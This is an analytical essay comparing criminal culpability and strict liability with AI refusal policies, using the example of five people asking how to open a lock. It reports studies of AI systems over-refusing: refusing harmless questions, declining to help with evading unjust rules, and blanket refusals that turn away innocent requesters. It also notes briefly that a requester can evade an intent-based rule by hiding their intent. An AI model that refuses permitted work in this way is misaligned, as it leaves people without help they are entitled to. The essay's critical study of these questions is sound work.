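# Criminal culpability and the refusal policies of AI systems

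## Conduct, culpability and what a refusal policy decides

Culpability, in criminal law, is the degree to which a person deserves blame for what they have done. To assess it, a court considers what the person meant and knew, whether the circumstances justified the act, and whether the person could understand and control it. Companies that run AI systems make a somewhat similar decision when they set a refusal policy, which is the trained behaviour, filters and account rules that determine which requests a system refuses to help with. Under some refusal policies, the decision depends partly on who is asking and why. Others are surface-based, meaning that the decision depends only on the wording or subject of the request.

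Someone might ask an AI system how to open a particular model of front-door lock without its key. The person asking (the requester) could be a locksmith hired by a householder who is locked out, a burglar, or a father whose toddler has shut herself inside an absent neighbour's house, with smoke coming under the door. A fourth requester has never stolen anything, but a man has threatened to maim her brother unless she gets into the house tonight and brings him what is in the safe. A fifth is a six-year-old who has just watched a cartoon about a heist and wants to try one next door.

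If all five got an answer, opened the lock and went in, a camera across the street would record much the same event five times. Criminal law assesses the five in stages, starting with the event itself.

### The act

Lawyers call the outward conduct that an offence forbids the actus reus. The *Model Penal Code* is a template that the American Law Institute completed in 1962, and more than thirty US states had adopted it at least in part by 1983. It requires a voluntary act, or a failure to do something that the person was physically able to do and had a legal duty to do. Reflexes, convulsions and movements during sleep are not voluntary acts, so a sleepwalker who leans on an unlatched door and falls into the hall has committed no offence.

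DocMcKee's *Statutory Modifications* sets out the Code's definition of burglary, which is entering a building or occupied structure, without permission, with the purpose of committing a crime inside. The *Pennsylvania Crimes Code* has nearly the same rule. The locksmith is not a burglar and needs no defence, because he has the householder's permission to enter. The father is not a burglar either, because he goes in to fetch his child, not to commit a crime. But he has still entered a neighbour's house uninvited and perhaps wrecked the lock, and he will need a defence for those acts.

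A person can have permission to enter a place and still enter it for a criminal purpose. In *State v. Thibeault*, a 1979 Maine case, Dale Thibeault had a friend's standing permission to enter the friend's apartment, and the prosecution argued that he went in to steal. According to LexPlug's study summary of the case, a person who enters with the lawful possessor's consent is not guilty of burglary, even if he intends to commit a crime inside. A guilty mind without the forbidden act is not enough for burglary, though theft remains a separate offence.

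Requesting instructions is more like carrying a lockpick than breaking in, and American law on carrying lockpicks also mostly depends on intent rather than the object. *Burglary Tools*, a guide to the state statutes, explains that the offense is possessing a tool in order to commit burglary, theft, trespass or a forced entry. Someone who carries bolt cutters to cut the padlock off another person's garage can be guilty, while a locksmith who carries picks with the owner's permission is not. TOOOL's *Lockpicking Laws in the United States*, a hobbyists' guide, sorts the states into four groups, none of which bans picks outright. The groups range from states where picks are legal by statute to states where the law is so ambiguous that the specific context matters.

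### The state of mind

Mens rea is the state of mind that an offence requires. By the mid-twentieth century, American courts used a confused set of terms for it, including "malice" and "wilfulness". Section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code* replaced them with four defined levels.

A person acts *purposely* when the result is their conscious object, as when a burglar opens a door in order to steal. The New York Courts' jury instruction for burglary defines intent in the same way, as a "conscious objective or purpose". A person acts *knowingly* with respect to a result when they are aware that it is practically certain to follow, whether or not they want it. Someone who drills out a stranger's lock to win a bet knows that the drill will ruin the lock, though that is not their aim.

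*Recklessness* is the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A man who hears children playing behind a door, shoulders it open anyway and injures one of them has been reckless. *Negligence* is the failure to notice a risk of the same kind that the person should have noticed, as when someone takes a blowtorch to a frozen lock without thinking about the wooden door around it. Under the Code, both require a gross deviation from the conduct of a law-abiding or reasonable person, so ordinary clumsiness does not qualify. Proof of a more culpable state of mind satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one, so proof of purpose satisfies a requirement of knowledge. If the definition of an offence does not specify a state of mind, the prosecution must prove at least recklessness.

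How much turns on the level is easiest to see where the outward result is fixed. The Code's homicide article, which Open Casebook's *Appendix* reprints, begins in every case with a death that the defendant caused. If he caused it purposely or knowingly, the crime is murder, a felony of the first degree. Ordinary recklessness makes it manslaughter, a second-degree felony, and negligence makes it negligent homicide, a third-degree felony. (Recklessness that shows extreme indifference to human life counts as murder too.)

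Whether a mistake of fact is a defence depends on the same levels of culpability. If the woman who hired the locksmith is a convincing thief and the house belongs to someone else, he has let a burglar into a stranger's home. Yet he believed he had the owner's permission and intended no crime, and under section 2.04 of the *Model Penal Code* a mistake is a defence when it rules out the state of mind that the offence requires. A careless mistake is therefore no defence to an offence that requires only negligence. A burglar who mistakes an occupied house for an empty shop is still guilty, but his mistake reduces the offence to the grade it would have been if the building had been an empty shop.

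Strict liability is criminal liability without proof of mens rea for at least one element of the offence. New Hampshire permits it for "violations", a class separate from felonies and misdemeanours, but its *General Requirements of Culpability* otherwise require one of the four levels of culpability. The usual objection to strict liability is that people who are not to blame can be convicted.

### Justification and excuse

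The locksmith has been cleared, but the law can distinguish further among the remaining four, because a person who did the forbidden act with the required state of mind may still have a defence. Ferzan (2011), in *Justification and Excuse*, explains that justifications and excuses both come after an admission or finding that the defendant committed the offence, and that each offers a reason not to punish the defendant for it.

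The legal philosopher John Gardner, in *Justification, Excuse, and Mitigation in Criminal Law*, explains the distinction using the example of hitting someone. To justify it is to explain why it was, all things considered, the right thing to do, while to excuse it is to admit that it was not right but plead that it was an understandable human reaction. The father's plea is a justification, usually called necessity, because breaking a lock is a lesser evil than leaving a child in a burning house. The woman whose brother is under threat has the excuse of duress. We can accept that she is not to blame, or not much, for emptying a neighbour's safe without thinking that she was right to do it.

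The six-year-old is harder to classify. Gardner puts infancy and insanity in a third class, denials of responsibility, separate from justifications and excuses, because someone who pleads duress defends their reaction as reasonable, while a small child or a person in psychosis makes no such claim. Others count infancy and insanity as excuses. This section follows the simpler scheme, since on either view the act is still wrong but the person is not to blame. The child and the psychotic person lack competence, the ability to understand what one is doing and to control it.

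These borders are not firm. Gardner describes a fire engine driver who runs a red light on the way to a fire and causes a serious accident. The driver may have acted rightly in an emergency, or merely understandably under pressure. Gardner thinks legal systems might differ on this, and one system might differ from case to case. According to the textbook section *§ 17.05 Justification versus Excuse*, the drafters of the Model Penal Code doubted that they could draw sensible lines at all and judged the added complexity not worth having. A defendant may not much care which defence applies, since either ends in acquittal, but other people might. Gardner reports that some theorists argue the victim of an attack may have the right to fight back if the attacker merely has an excuse, but not if the attack is justified. On that view, the label affects what third parties may do, including anyone whom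 a requester asks for help.

The encyclopedia article *Justification* divides the inquiry into three questions, asked in a fixed order: whether the act violated a norm of the criminal law, whether the violation was justified, and whether the person is accountable for it. The locksmith violated no norm, and the father's violation was justified. The threatened woman and the child committed unjustified violations but are not accountable for them. Only the burglar is accountable for an unjustified violation.

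### What a refusal policy can see

A court reaches these answers after the event, with witnesses, but an AI system has to reply within seconds using whatever input it has. Developers have published fairly exact accounts of what that input contains. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, treats it as a list of messages from OpenAI, the developer of the application, the user and tools such as a web browser, along with the model's own earlier replies. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long to process whole, the service truncates it, giving priority to the newest and most relevant parts. OpenAI adds that in applications built by other companies, the assistant cannot tell whether there is a user distinct from the developer.

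A company that builds a product on a model can greatly affect which requests the model refuses. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, the corresponding document for Anthropic's models, call such a company an operator and allow it to give standing instructions, such as to trust what users say about their occupation. A locksmith who asks through a trade supplier's app with that instruction is more likely to get help than one who asks a general-purpose chatbot. Account data sometimes helps too, although it doesn't distinguish the six-year-old at her mother's laptop from her mother. OpenAI lets some rules vary with characteristics of the user such as age, and in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) it announced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17.

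If the five requesters type the bare question from ordinary adult accounts, with no earlier conversation, the system receives the same text five times, which doesn't mention the door, the smoke or the man making threats. Askell and colleagues write that a model's decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices" because many people with different purposes send the same words. A requester can add a reason, but the burglar can give the same reason as the father, and the model usually cannot check it. Even an honest explanation may make a refusal more likely. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026) reports that unverifiable claims of authority made four small open-weight models refuse harmless questions more often, although this may not hold for larger systems.

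A developer can have some rules that depend only on what is requested and others that also depend on the requester's purpose. OpenAI bars its models from giving a precise recipe for methamphetamine, whatever the context. It also has them refuse a user who indicates illicit intent, even where they would give someone else the same information. A burglar may therefore get an answer under the second rule by not mentioning the burglary.

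### Three minds

Arguments about whether a system should answer the lock request can easily confuse the requester's state of mind with the AI system's or the developer's. In *Claude's Constitution*, a locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who teaches a lockpicking class to someone who then breaks in. The locksmith there represents the AI system, and the comparison is about a helper's blame, whereas the locksmith in the example above is the person asking. OpenAI's rule about declared illicit intent also involves both the requester and the assistant. The requester's state of mind triggers the rule, but the stated reason for it is that the assistant would implicitly endorse the behaviour by helping. OpenAI also lists protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among its goals, which is a concern about the developer.

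Legal writers who ask who is guilty when an AI system contributes to a crime have had to consider the user's state of mind separately from the developer's. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) treats the criminal user as the straightforward case, a person who commits the act and intends to commit it. The developer's culpability is harder to judge. The developer can reply that it built in safeguards against unlawful use and that the user got round them. Unlike a passenger who could have prevented a car crash, the developer is also not present when the user types the prompt.

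The system's own mental state is the hardest of the three to determine, and proposals for dealing with it tend to rely on the intentions of people. *Operational Agency* (2026) offers an AI system's goal-directedness as a proxy for mens rea, but would have courts look for it in the purpose for which someone designed and deployed the system. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) discusses imputing an intention to the system from its designer's indirect intent. It finds the reasoning in the European Union's AI Act circular, because a developer can count as intending whatever was foreseeable. Foreseeability does not establish intent, however. Under the Model Penal Code, a developer who should have foreseen a harm may have been negligent, which is three levels of culpability below acting with purpose.

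Strict liability can be criticized because it convicts people regardless of their state of mind. A refusal affects the requester, so comparing it to strict liability concerns the requester's state of mind. The culpability of the system or its developer may also be a reason to refuse, but that needs a separate argument.

A surface-based policy that refuses the lock request refuses the locksmith and the father along with the burglar. *Blind Refusal* (2026) documents a related pattern, in which language models decline to help users evade unjust, absurd and illegitimate rules. Do such policies repeat the error for which critics condemn strict liability? Or does that criticism fail because a refusal differs so much from a conviction and the system has so little information about the person asking? Either answer leaves open what intent, necessity, duress and competence should mean for a system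 that must respond before anyone has touched the lock and usually cannot check what people tell it.

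## Strict liability: the objections and the defence

If entering a building without the owner's permission were a strict-liability offence, a court would have to convict a locksmith even if a convincing thief had tricked him into opening a stranger's house. Few serious crimes work this way, but since the mid-nineteenth century legislatures and judges in Britain, the United States and Canada have created a great many lesser offences that do.

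### Tobacco, milk and narcotics

In 1814 an English court held that a seller of impure food was guilty only if he had known about the impurity. In 1846, in *Regina v. Woodrow*, English judges held a dealer liable for adulterated tobacco even though he neither knew about the adulteration nor had any cause to suspect it. Baron Parke, one of the judges, admitted that an innocent man might suffer for failing to examine his stock or get a warranty from his supplier. But he thought the public would suffer more if officers had to prove what each dealer knew, since they could seldom do so.

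Justice Robert Jackson retold this history in his opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Morissette v. United States* (1952), and found that American courts had moved the same way at about the same time. In 1849 Connecticut allowed the conviction of a tavernkeeper who had sold drink to a habitual drunkard without knowing the buyer was one, and in the 1860s Massachusetts did the same for sellers of adulterated milk. Jackson attributed the change to industry. Machines, fast traffic, crowded cities and widely distributed goods meant that one person's neglect could hurt many strangers, so lawmakers wrote detailed regulations and attached criminal penalties to them.

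Lawyers call the results public-welfare offences. Jackson noted that they often punish the creation of a danger rather than an actual injury, and that the accused can usually prevent a violation with no more care than society might reasonably expect. He added that penalties are commonly small and that a conviction does not gravely damage a person's reputation. Courts have relied on these features ever since, although some leading cases lack one or more of them.

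The plainest argument for strict liability is in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Balint* (1922). Federal prosecutors had charged Balint and others with selling derivatives of opium and coca leaves without the order form that the Narcotic Act of 1914 required. The trial court dismissed the indictment because it did not accuse the defendants of knowing what the drugs were. The Supreme Court, where nobody appeared for the defendants, reversed. Chief Justice William Howard Taft reasoned that Congress had weighed the injustice of punishing an innocent seller against the danger to innocent buyers, and had chosen to protect the buyers. A dealer therefore had to find out, at his own peril, whether the Act covered what he sold. Taft thought Congress had probably also considered that sellers have the opportunity to discover the facts and that prosecutors have difficulty proving knowledge.

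Two decades later, in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the court applied this reasoning to a manager. Buffalo Pharmacal bought drugs from manufacturers, repackaged them and shipped them under its own label. Prosecutors charged the company and Dotterweich, its president and general manager, over a bottle of laxative and a bottle of heart tablets, alleging that both were misbranded and the tablets also adulterated. Dotterweich had no personal connection with either shipment, according to the appeal court's opinion in *United States v. Buffalo Pharmacal Co*. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted him. The appeal court overturned his conviction, and the U.S. Supreme Court restored it.

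Justice Felix Frankfurter conceded that such a law could cause hardship to a person "otherwise innocent". He wrote that Congress had preferred to put the hardship on people who at least had the opportunity to inform themselves, rather than on a wholly helpless public. The statute did give immunity to a trader who had a signed guaranty from his supplier. Frankfurter declined to say how far down a company liability extended and left that to the good sense of prosecutors, judges and juries. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, arguing that guilt is personal and that nobody had even claimed Dotterweich knew about the drugs.

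Taft's comparison of innocent sellers with innocent buyers is persuasive because a dealer can ask his supplier about a powder or send a sample to a chemist, while a buyer cannot test it. The comparison is weaker for a company president, who cannot inspect every bottle, though he can set up a system of inspection. The penalty in *Balint* was also substantial, with a maximum, as Frankfurter noted, of five years in prison.

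### Where the courts drew limits

In December 1948 a Michigan scrap collector named Morissette went deer hunting, unsuccessfully, on an Air Force bombing range. To cover the cost of the trip, he loaded his truck in full daylight with three tons of spent practice-bomb casings, which the Air Force had dumped in heaps and left to rust, some for four years or more. He flattened the casings with a tractor and sold them for $84. He told investigators what he had done and said he had thought the casings were abandoned. The trial judge would not let the jury consider that belief, ruling that intent was "presumed by his own act". The jury convicted him, and he faced two months in prison or a $200 fine.

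The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Jackson wrote that stealing was a common-law crime that had always required intent, and that Congress did not remove the requirement merely by leaving it out of a statute on stealing government property. The jury had to decide intent from all the circumstances, not only the act of taking. Jurors might have disbelieved Morissette because he knew whose land he was on and had asked nobody for permission, or believed him because of his openness and the state of the casings. Jackson did not try to draw a precise line between crimes that need a mental element and crimes that do not.

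The House of Lords, then England's highest court, set its own limit on strict liability in *Sweet v Parsley* (1969). Stephanie Sweet, a teacher in Oxford, had rented a farmhouse outside the city. She found the daily drive impractical, so she let the rooms cheaply and kept one for herself. In June 1967 police searched the house while she was away. They found cannabis resin and LSD hidden in the garden and cigarette ends containing cannabis in the kitchen. The magistrates accepted that she had "no knowledge whatever" of the smoking, but they convicted her of being concerned in the management of premises used for smoking cannabis and fined her £25.

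The Law Lords quashed the conviction. Lord Reid said that judges had presumed for centuries that Parliament did not intend to make criminals of people who were in no way blameworthy. A court must therefore read mens rea into a statute that does not mention it, unless the wording or the circumstances show that Parliament must have meant otherwise. He accepted that a statute's silence could mean strict liability in what he called quasi-criminal matters, but he did not consider letting rooms to people who smoke cannabis to be one of them.

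In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Staples v. United States* (1994), police and federal agents had searched Staples's home and found an AR-15, a rifle that normally fires one shot for each pull of the trigger. Someone had filed away a metal stop and fitted military parts so that it could fire continuously. This made it a machine gun under federal law, and possessing one unregistered carried up to ten years in prison. Staples testified that the rifle had never fired automatically while he had it. The trial judge told the jury that it was enough if he knew he had a dangerous device of a type likely to be regulated. The jury convicted him, and he was sentenced to five years' probation and a $5,000 fine.

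The Supreme Court held that the prosecution should have had to prove that Staples knew about the features that made his rifle a machine gun. Justice Clarence Thomas distinguished guns from narcotics and hand grenades. He reasoned that anyone who owns a grenade can expect strict regulation, but roughly half of American homes contained a gun, and people had long owned guns lawfully. The heavy penalty also supported requiring proof of knowledge. Thomas called the holding narrow, and two justices dissented. In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), the court later applied the presumption in favour of mens rea to doctors accused of unauthorised prescribing.

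*Staples* also made *Balint* look less severe. On Thomas's reading, the prosecution in *Balint* had to prove that the defendants knew they were selling drugs, but not that they knew the drugs were narcotics covered by the Act, so a person who honestly thought he was selling flour would have been acquitted. Yet all these limits are presumptions about what a legislature intended, and a legislature can override them by writing clearly. Courts also do not always apply them generously. In 1986 the House of Lords upheld the conviction of a pharmacy that had supplied drugs on forged prescriptions, although nobody suggested that it was at fault.

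### Blame and fair opportunity

Justice Brian Dickson, who wrote the Supreme Court of Canada's judgment in *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)* (1978), thought the most telling argument against convicting people who are not to blame was that it violates fundamental principles of penal liability. Francis Sayre, the American scholar whose 1933 article is the standard treatment of public-welfare offences, was willing to accept strict liability where the fine was slight, but he thought it unsound to imprison someone for a substantial term without letting him prove an honest and reasonable mistake.

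Defenders answer that the penalties are usually slight. An English judge said in 1889 that nobody need be shocked when a person who has unknowingly harmed the public interest pays a small sum. That seems right about parking fines. Dickson replied that the accused in a regulatory case also loses time, pays lawyers, goes through a trial and bears the stigma of conviction, however much the prosecution plays it down. Fines that were once $20 or $25 had also reached thousands of dollars by 1978, and the pollution statute before him allowed up to a year's imprisonment on a second conviction. Sweet's case suggests that the size of a fine is a poor guide to the harm a conviction does, since the fine was only £25 but the conviction still linked a teacher to a drugs offence.

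The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968) that the law should punish people only if they had the capacity and a fair opportunity to obey it. When liability depends on choice, people can plan their lives knowing that they will be left alone if they keep to the rules. Under strict liability they lose that assurance, because someone can try hard to obey and still be convicted. This objection doesn't depend on matching punishment to wickedness, so it would stand even if the only purpose of punishment were to prevent crime.

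One reply is that the opportunity comes earlier. Nobody is obliged to trade in narcotics, and a person who chooses to can learn the rules, buy insurance and check the stock. Douglas Draycott, who argued the prosecution's case in the House of Lords, said similarly that people who manage premises were a special class who had taken on an occupation and its responsibilities. This reply works quite well for the defendants in *Balint* but badly for Sweet because, as Lord Reid pointed out, the greatest vigilance cannot stop lodgers or their guests from smoking in their own rooms. Hundreds of thousands of people who sublet or took in lodgers would have run the same daily risk, and the only sure way to avoid it would have been to stop letting rooms.

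### Whether it prevents anything

Herbert Packer, an American law professor, argued in a 1962 article on mens rea and the Supreme Court that strict liability is ineffective as well as unjust. In his view, someone who doesn't know the facts that make his conduct criminal has not shown that he is dangerous or needs deterring. If he has already taken every reasonable precaution, the threat of punishment gives him nothing more to do. The judges in *Lim Chin Aik v. Regina*, an appeal from Singapore to the Privy Council in London, used similar reasoning to interpret statutes. They held that if strict liability would convict people whose conduct could not affect observance of the law, the legislature probably did not intend it, even if the statute deals with a grave social evil.

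The usual argument for strict liability is that traders will take more care if they know that no excuse will help them. Dickson replied that there was no evidence of this. He asked whether a person who already takes every reasonable precaution would take more, knowing that these precautions would be no defence if something still went wrong.

But there is a better defence, which relies mainly on Hart's own reply to Jeremy Bentham. Bentham had argued that punishing people with good excuses is pointless because the threat could not have influenced them. Hart pointed out that this does not follow, because punishing a blameless person might still deter others, including those who would otherwise break the law in the hope of faking an excuse. A dairyman who waters his milk cannot escape conviction by blaming his supplier if the court accepts that excuse from no one. Draycott made a practical version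 of the point, saying that a law with a large mesh lets many guilty people escape, while a court can give an innocent person caught in a fine mesh an absolute discharge, which is a conviction without punishment.

Packer's objection is strongest against punishing people who could have done nothing. Whether it holds for the total effect of a strict rule depends on how many guilty people would otherwise lie successfully, which neither the judges nor their critics had measured. Hart did not think the possible gain settled the matter, because sacrificing careful people to deter careless ones is unfair to the careful people even if it works.

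The other practical argument for strict liability is that mens rea is hard to prove. Lord Reid partly agreed with Baron Parke, accepting that putting the full burden of proving it on the prosecution can lead to many unjust acquittals. In a regulatory system with thousands of petty cases, inquiring into each person's intent might also bring enforcement close to a halt. One reply is that juries routinely infer knowledge from circumstances. Thomas observed in *Staples* that anyone who fires a fully automatic weapon will discover what it is. Another reply is that the extra work may be small. Dickson noted that courts already hear evidence of care when they decide the sentence, so they might as well hear it when they decide guilt.

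### Effects on everyone else

Draycott told the Law Lords that a person who let a remote farmhouse to "beatniks" did so at her peril. Lord Reid thought it would be going a very long way to expect managers to turn away everyone of "slovenly or exotic appearance", and added that drug-taking was not confined to people who looked unusual. Some of the people harmed by such caution would be lodgers who had never touched cannabis but could not get a room, and they would never appear in court to complain.

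Strict liability can thus discourage lawful activity that is close to an offence. *Staples* contains another example, although Thomas used it to show what Congress could not have intended. He described a person who inherits a gun and leaves it untouched in the attic, not knowing that wear or a secret modification has turned it into a machine gun. If ignorance were no defence, a cautious heir would refuse the gun or pay a gunsmith to examine it, even though it is probably legal.

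Strict liability is sometimes meant to discourage people from an activity. Congress would hardly have minded if some dealers had left the narcotics trade after *Balint*. The weight of this objection depends on the value of what people give up, and on whether they could take an easier precaution instead. Cheap rooms for young people in Oxford were worth more than Draycott's argument allowed, and no precaution would reliably have worked.

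A further worry concerns the effect of unjust convictions on the public. Lord Reid warned that every manifestly unjust conviction that becomes known undermines confidence in the law. Sayre thought a community would be so outraged by substantial punishment of entirely innocent people that it would stop the law from being enforced. Jackson imagined a jury refusing to brand Morissette a thief, and that label was much of what was at stake. If courts call people thieves for salvaging what they believed was junk, the public learns less from hearing that someone is a thief.

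It is less clear that this happens with minor regulations. Most people can tell a parking ticket from a theft conviction, and the label "public-welfare offence" is partly meant to keep the two apart. The danger arises when the same courts handle both with the same procedures and vocabulary, or when a legislature adds a strict-liability offence to a statute about serious crime.

### Wootton's challenge

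Barbara Wootton, a British social scientist and magistrate, defended strict liability more boldly in *Crime and the Criminal Law* (1963). She argued that courts should aim to prevent harmful acts rather than punish wickedness. A driver who kills a pedestrian by accident causes a death just as a murderer does, she reasoned, and society has an interest in preventing both. A court should therefore first establish who did the forbidden act, and consider that person's state of mind only afterwards, when deciding what, if anything, would prevent a repeat. On this view, strict liability is a step towards better principles of criminal law rather than an awkward exception to the existing ones.

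Wootton's proposal avoids some of the earlier criticism. The court could find that a blameless person had broken the rule and then do nothing to him. A conviction would also no longer imply that anyone was wicked. Hart objected that any accident could still bring officials into a person's life with compulsory powers, and that no amount of law-abiding choice would reliably keep them out. I think this objection survives even a complete reform of sentencing. The complaints about blame and stigma might not, but they still apply to the courts that convicted Sweet and Morissette, which did not follow Wootton's plan.

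### The Canadian compromise

Most of the arguments above assume that the law must either require full mens rea or ignore fault entirely. Dickson thought that assumption was mistaken. The city of Sault Ste. Marie, in Ontario, hired a company in 1970 to dispose of its rubbish. The company buried some freshwater springs beside Cannon Creek and piled waste on top until a steep mound stood within twenty feet of the water. Pollution followed, and a court convicted the company. Prosecutors also charged the city with discharging the waste, or with causing or permitting the discharge. One court acquitted the city, another convicted it, a third quashed the conviction and a fourth ordered a new trial.

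The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order for a new trial and sorted offences into three classes. For true crimes, the prosecution must prove a mental element such as intention or recklessness. For absolute-liability offences, it has to prove only the forbidden act, and even an accused who was entirely free of fault has no defence. Dickson placed a third class between these two, in which the prosecution again proves only the act, but the accused can escape conviction by proving due diligence. The accused must show that, more likely than not, they either took all reasonable care or reasonably believed in a mistaken set of facts that, if true, would have made the act innocent.

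Dickson called the middle class "strict liability", but in the broader sense defined earlier, his absolute class is strict liability too. Public-welfare offences now belong to the middle class by default, and an offence is absolute only if the legislature has made that clear. The city had offered no evidence of due diligence and the trial judge had not considered the defence, so the new trial would decide whether the city had been at fault.

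The idea predated Dickson. Australia's High Court had accepted honest and reasonable mistake as a general excuse in *Proudman v. Dayman* (1941), and Sayre had proposed moving the burden of proof to the accused for offences punishable by imprisonment. Lord Reid had also suggested shifting the burden, or requiring gross negligence, to avoid convicting blameless people on serious charges. Dickson added a clear default for a whole class of offences.

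The due diligence defence meets much of the criticism of strict liability. Careful people can avoid being convicted, so the threat of conviction encourages precautions they can actually take, and prosecutors do not have to prove a state of mind. But an accused who took care and cannot prove it will still be convicted. A large company with inspection records is likely to prove its care more easily than a small trader who made the same checks but kept no records.

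Much also depends on how an offence is classified. In *R. v. Hickey*, an Ontario case from 1976, a driver accused of speeding had relied on a speedometer that a police test showed to be faulty. One court accepted his reasonable mistake as a defence. The Court of Appeal restored the conviction because it held that speeding was an absolute-liability offence. Dickson remarked that the court gave no reasons for that classification. In 1985 the Supreme Court of Canada held that the constitution does not allow a legislature to combine absolute liability with possible imprisonment.

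The objections can be restated as tests for any rule that disregards what a person knew or intended:

1. The rule punishes or condemns people who are not to blame. This has less force if the consequence is slight and carries no stigma.
2. People cannot avoid the consequence by choosing to obey and taking reasonable care. A defender can answer that they freely entered a risky activity with notice of the rule.
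3. Applying the rule to careful people prevents no harm, because they could not have done anything more. The objection fails to the extent that the rule makes other people more careful or stops them from escaping with false excuses.
4. The rule leads people to give up lawful activities close to the prohibited one, or to deny them to others. How much this matters depends on the value of those activities and the cost of safer alternatives.
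5. The rule treats innocent and guilty people alike, so that the public learns less from its condemnation and respects it less. This is a weaker objection if people already regard the rule as routine regulation.

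## Which objections apply when the response is a refusal and not a punishment

Someone who thinks that refusal policies can repeat the mistake of strict liability might argue like this:

1. Strict liability is objectionable because it burdens people without asking whether they were at fault or had a justification or an excuse.
2. Some refusal policies burden people in the same way.
3. Whatever makes this objectionable in law is also present in a refusal.
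4. So those refusal policies are objectionable for the same reasons.

The first premise is the usual criticism of strict liability, which Wootton rejected but many judges accept. The second is a factual claim that would be true of a system that refuses everyone who asks how to open a lock without its key. The third is the hardest to defend because a refusal differs from a conviction in ways relevant to the criticism.

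### What a conviction does that a refusal does not

A court that convicts someone takes away money, liberty or a clean record. An AI system that refuses leaves the requester with everything they had before they asked. The locksmith keeps his tools and his good name, and loses an answer. That is usually a smaller loss than a conviction, though not always. Stephanie Sweet's fine was £25, whereas the father outside the smoking house could lose a child while he hunts for another way in. (He should probably break a window.)

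A refusal also comes before any harm. When an AI system declines to explain how to pick a lock, nobody has broken in yet, so there is no offence to blame anyone for. Even for a user who is planning a burglary, the refusal is a precaution and not a punishment. People accept precautions that affect the innocent far more readily than punishments that do. Airports search every passenger, for example, and an innocent passenger may resent the queue but has no reason to feel that he has been found guilty.

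The judge at Morissette's trial heard an explanation and would not let the jury consider it. A system that receives only the lock question has no explanation to disregard, and its developer has to choose one answer for all five requesters. This defence works only while the requester says nothing more. If the father mentions the child and the smoke, and the policy still gives those facts no weight, the policy again resembles Morissette's trial, except that a jury could have tested Morissette's story and the system usually can't test the father's.

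A refused requester is worse off than a defendant in one respect, because he gets no hearing. Even under strict liability, a defendant gets a trial on whether he did the act, and can appeal. But the requester can reword the question or try a different system within a minute, while a convicted defendant cannot choose another court to retry him.

The existence of other sources is a weaker defence of refusal than it seems. If lockpicking videos are easy to find, a refusal does the locksmith little harm, but it also does little to stop the burglar. The videos also help the burglar more than the father, because the burglar can spend an evening watching them and the father has only a few minutes.

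Prescription rules and explosives licences are the best evidence against the third premise. In the United States, a patient needs a prescription to buy most antibiotics, and a builder needs a federal licence or permit to buy dynamite. Both rules stop many careful people from buying things they would have used safely, yet hardly anyone calls them unjust punishment. Critics of *Balint* object to the threat of prison for an unknowing seller, not to the requirement that sales be made on an order form. A refusal is more like that requirement than like the threat of prison.

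But these schemes take account of individual circumstances more than the comparison suggests. A doctor examines the patient before writing the prescription, and a government agency checks the builder's background. A person with a good reason can usually get what they need after some delay and paperwork. A policy that refuses everyone, with no equivalent of the doctor or the permit, is harsher than the rules its defenders cite.

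### Why any rule gets some cases wrong

A defender could concede that a surface-based policy refuses people it shouldn't and reply that every rule does the same. The American legal philosopher Frederick Schauer gave the standard account of this in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). He argued that a rule rests on a generalisation that someone adopted for a purpose. His example is a restaurant that bans dogs to stop them annoying customers. The ban is over-inclusive because it keeps out a placid dog that would have annoyed nobody, and it is also under-inclusive because it does nothing about a customer who shouts into a telephone all evening.

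Exceptions, such as one for guide dogs, can narrow the gap between the rule and its purpose, but no finite list of them will close it. If the waiter may admit any dog that seems well behaved, the restaurant no longer has a rule about dogs, only an instruction to prevent annoyance that depends on the waiter's judgement. For Schauer, something is a rule only if people apply it even when doing so fails to serve its purpose.

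A policy of refusing to explain how to open locks is both too broad and too narrow. It applies to the locksmith and the father, but not to a burglar who asks when a family is likely to be on holiday.

Schauer thought critics of rules too often compare them with perfect judgement, when the real alternative is the judgement of people who are hurried, biased or easily fooled. If those people's mistakes would do more damage than the rule's, the rule is the better choice, even when its mistakes are easy to point out. Rules also save time and let other people predict decisions. Whether these advantages are worth the errors depends on the setting.

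Suppose that 10,000 people ask about the lock in a year and ten of them are burglars. A flat rule refuses all of them, including 9,990 innocent people. A system that asks for a reason might help 9,000 of the innocent people and eight of the burglars, because burglars can lie. The flat rule is better only if the harm the answer enables those eight burglars to do outweighs the good it does for the 9,000. That is doubtful for a front-door lock, since a burglar could get in about as easily with a brick. If the question were how to grow a dangerous pathogen, eight liars might be enough to cause a disaster, and a flat rule would be easy to defend.

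In a later book, *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), Schauer added that judging people individually also relies on generalisations. A system that helps everyone who claims to be a locksmith relies on the generalisation that most of them are telling the truth. That may be a much better generalisation than "people who ask about locks are burglars", but it will also be wrong about someone.

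### Whether a refusal condemns anyone

The objection that strict liability punishes blameless people mostly does not apply here, because a refusal is not a punishment. The objection that it condemns them is harder to dismiss. An AI system can simply decline a request, but if it tells the requester that they have asked for something wrong, the refusal carries at least a little of the stigma that troubled Dickson.

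Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, measured how often AI systems do this. They took 200 prompts from two existing collections, one built to test refusals and one of real conversations with chatbots. An automated safety classifier had labelled all the prompts unsafe, in 14 categories from defamation to violent crime. The researchers sent every prompt to 12 models from six companies and reran four of the models in a reasoning mode, which gave 3,200 responses. Another model, GPT-5.5, then sorted the responses. Two of the researchers had coded 100 responses by hand. For about 91% of the refusals in that set, GPT-5.5 agreed with their final labels on whether the refusal criticised the request.

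The models refused 77% of the time. They gave an ethical reason, such as harm or illegality, in 70% of refusals and no reason in 23%. They cited the company's rules, which would have put the responsibility for refusing on the company, in only 6%. Most models explicitly described the request or its purpose as wrong in 55% to 91% of their refusals, but three older models seldom did, GPT-4o in 4% and two Llama models in 10% and 11%. The share of refusals that included an apology fell from more than 90% for OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 to between 0% and 4% by early 2026.

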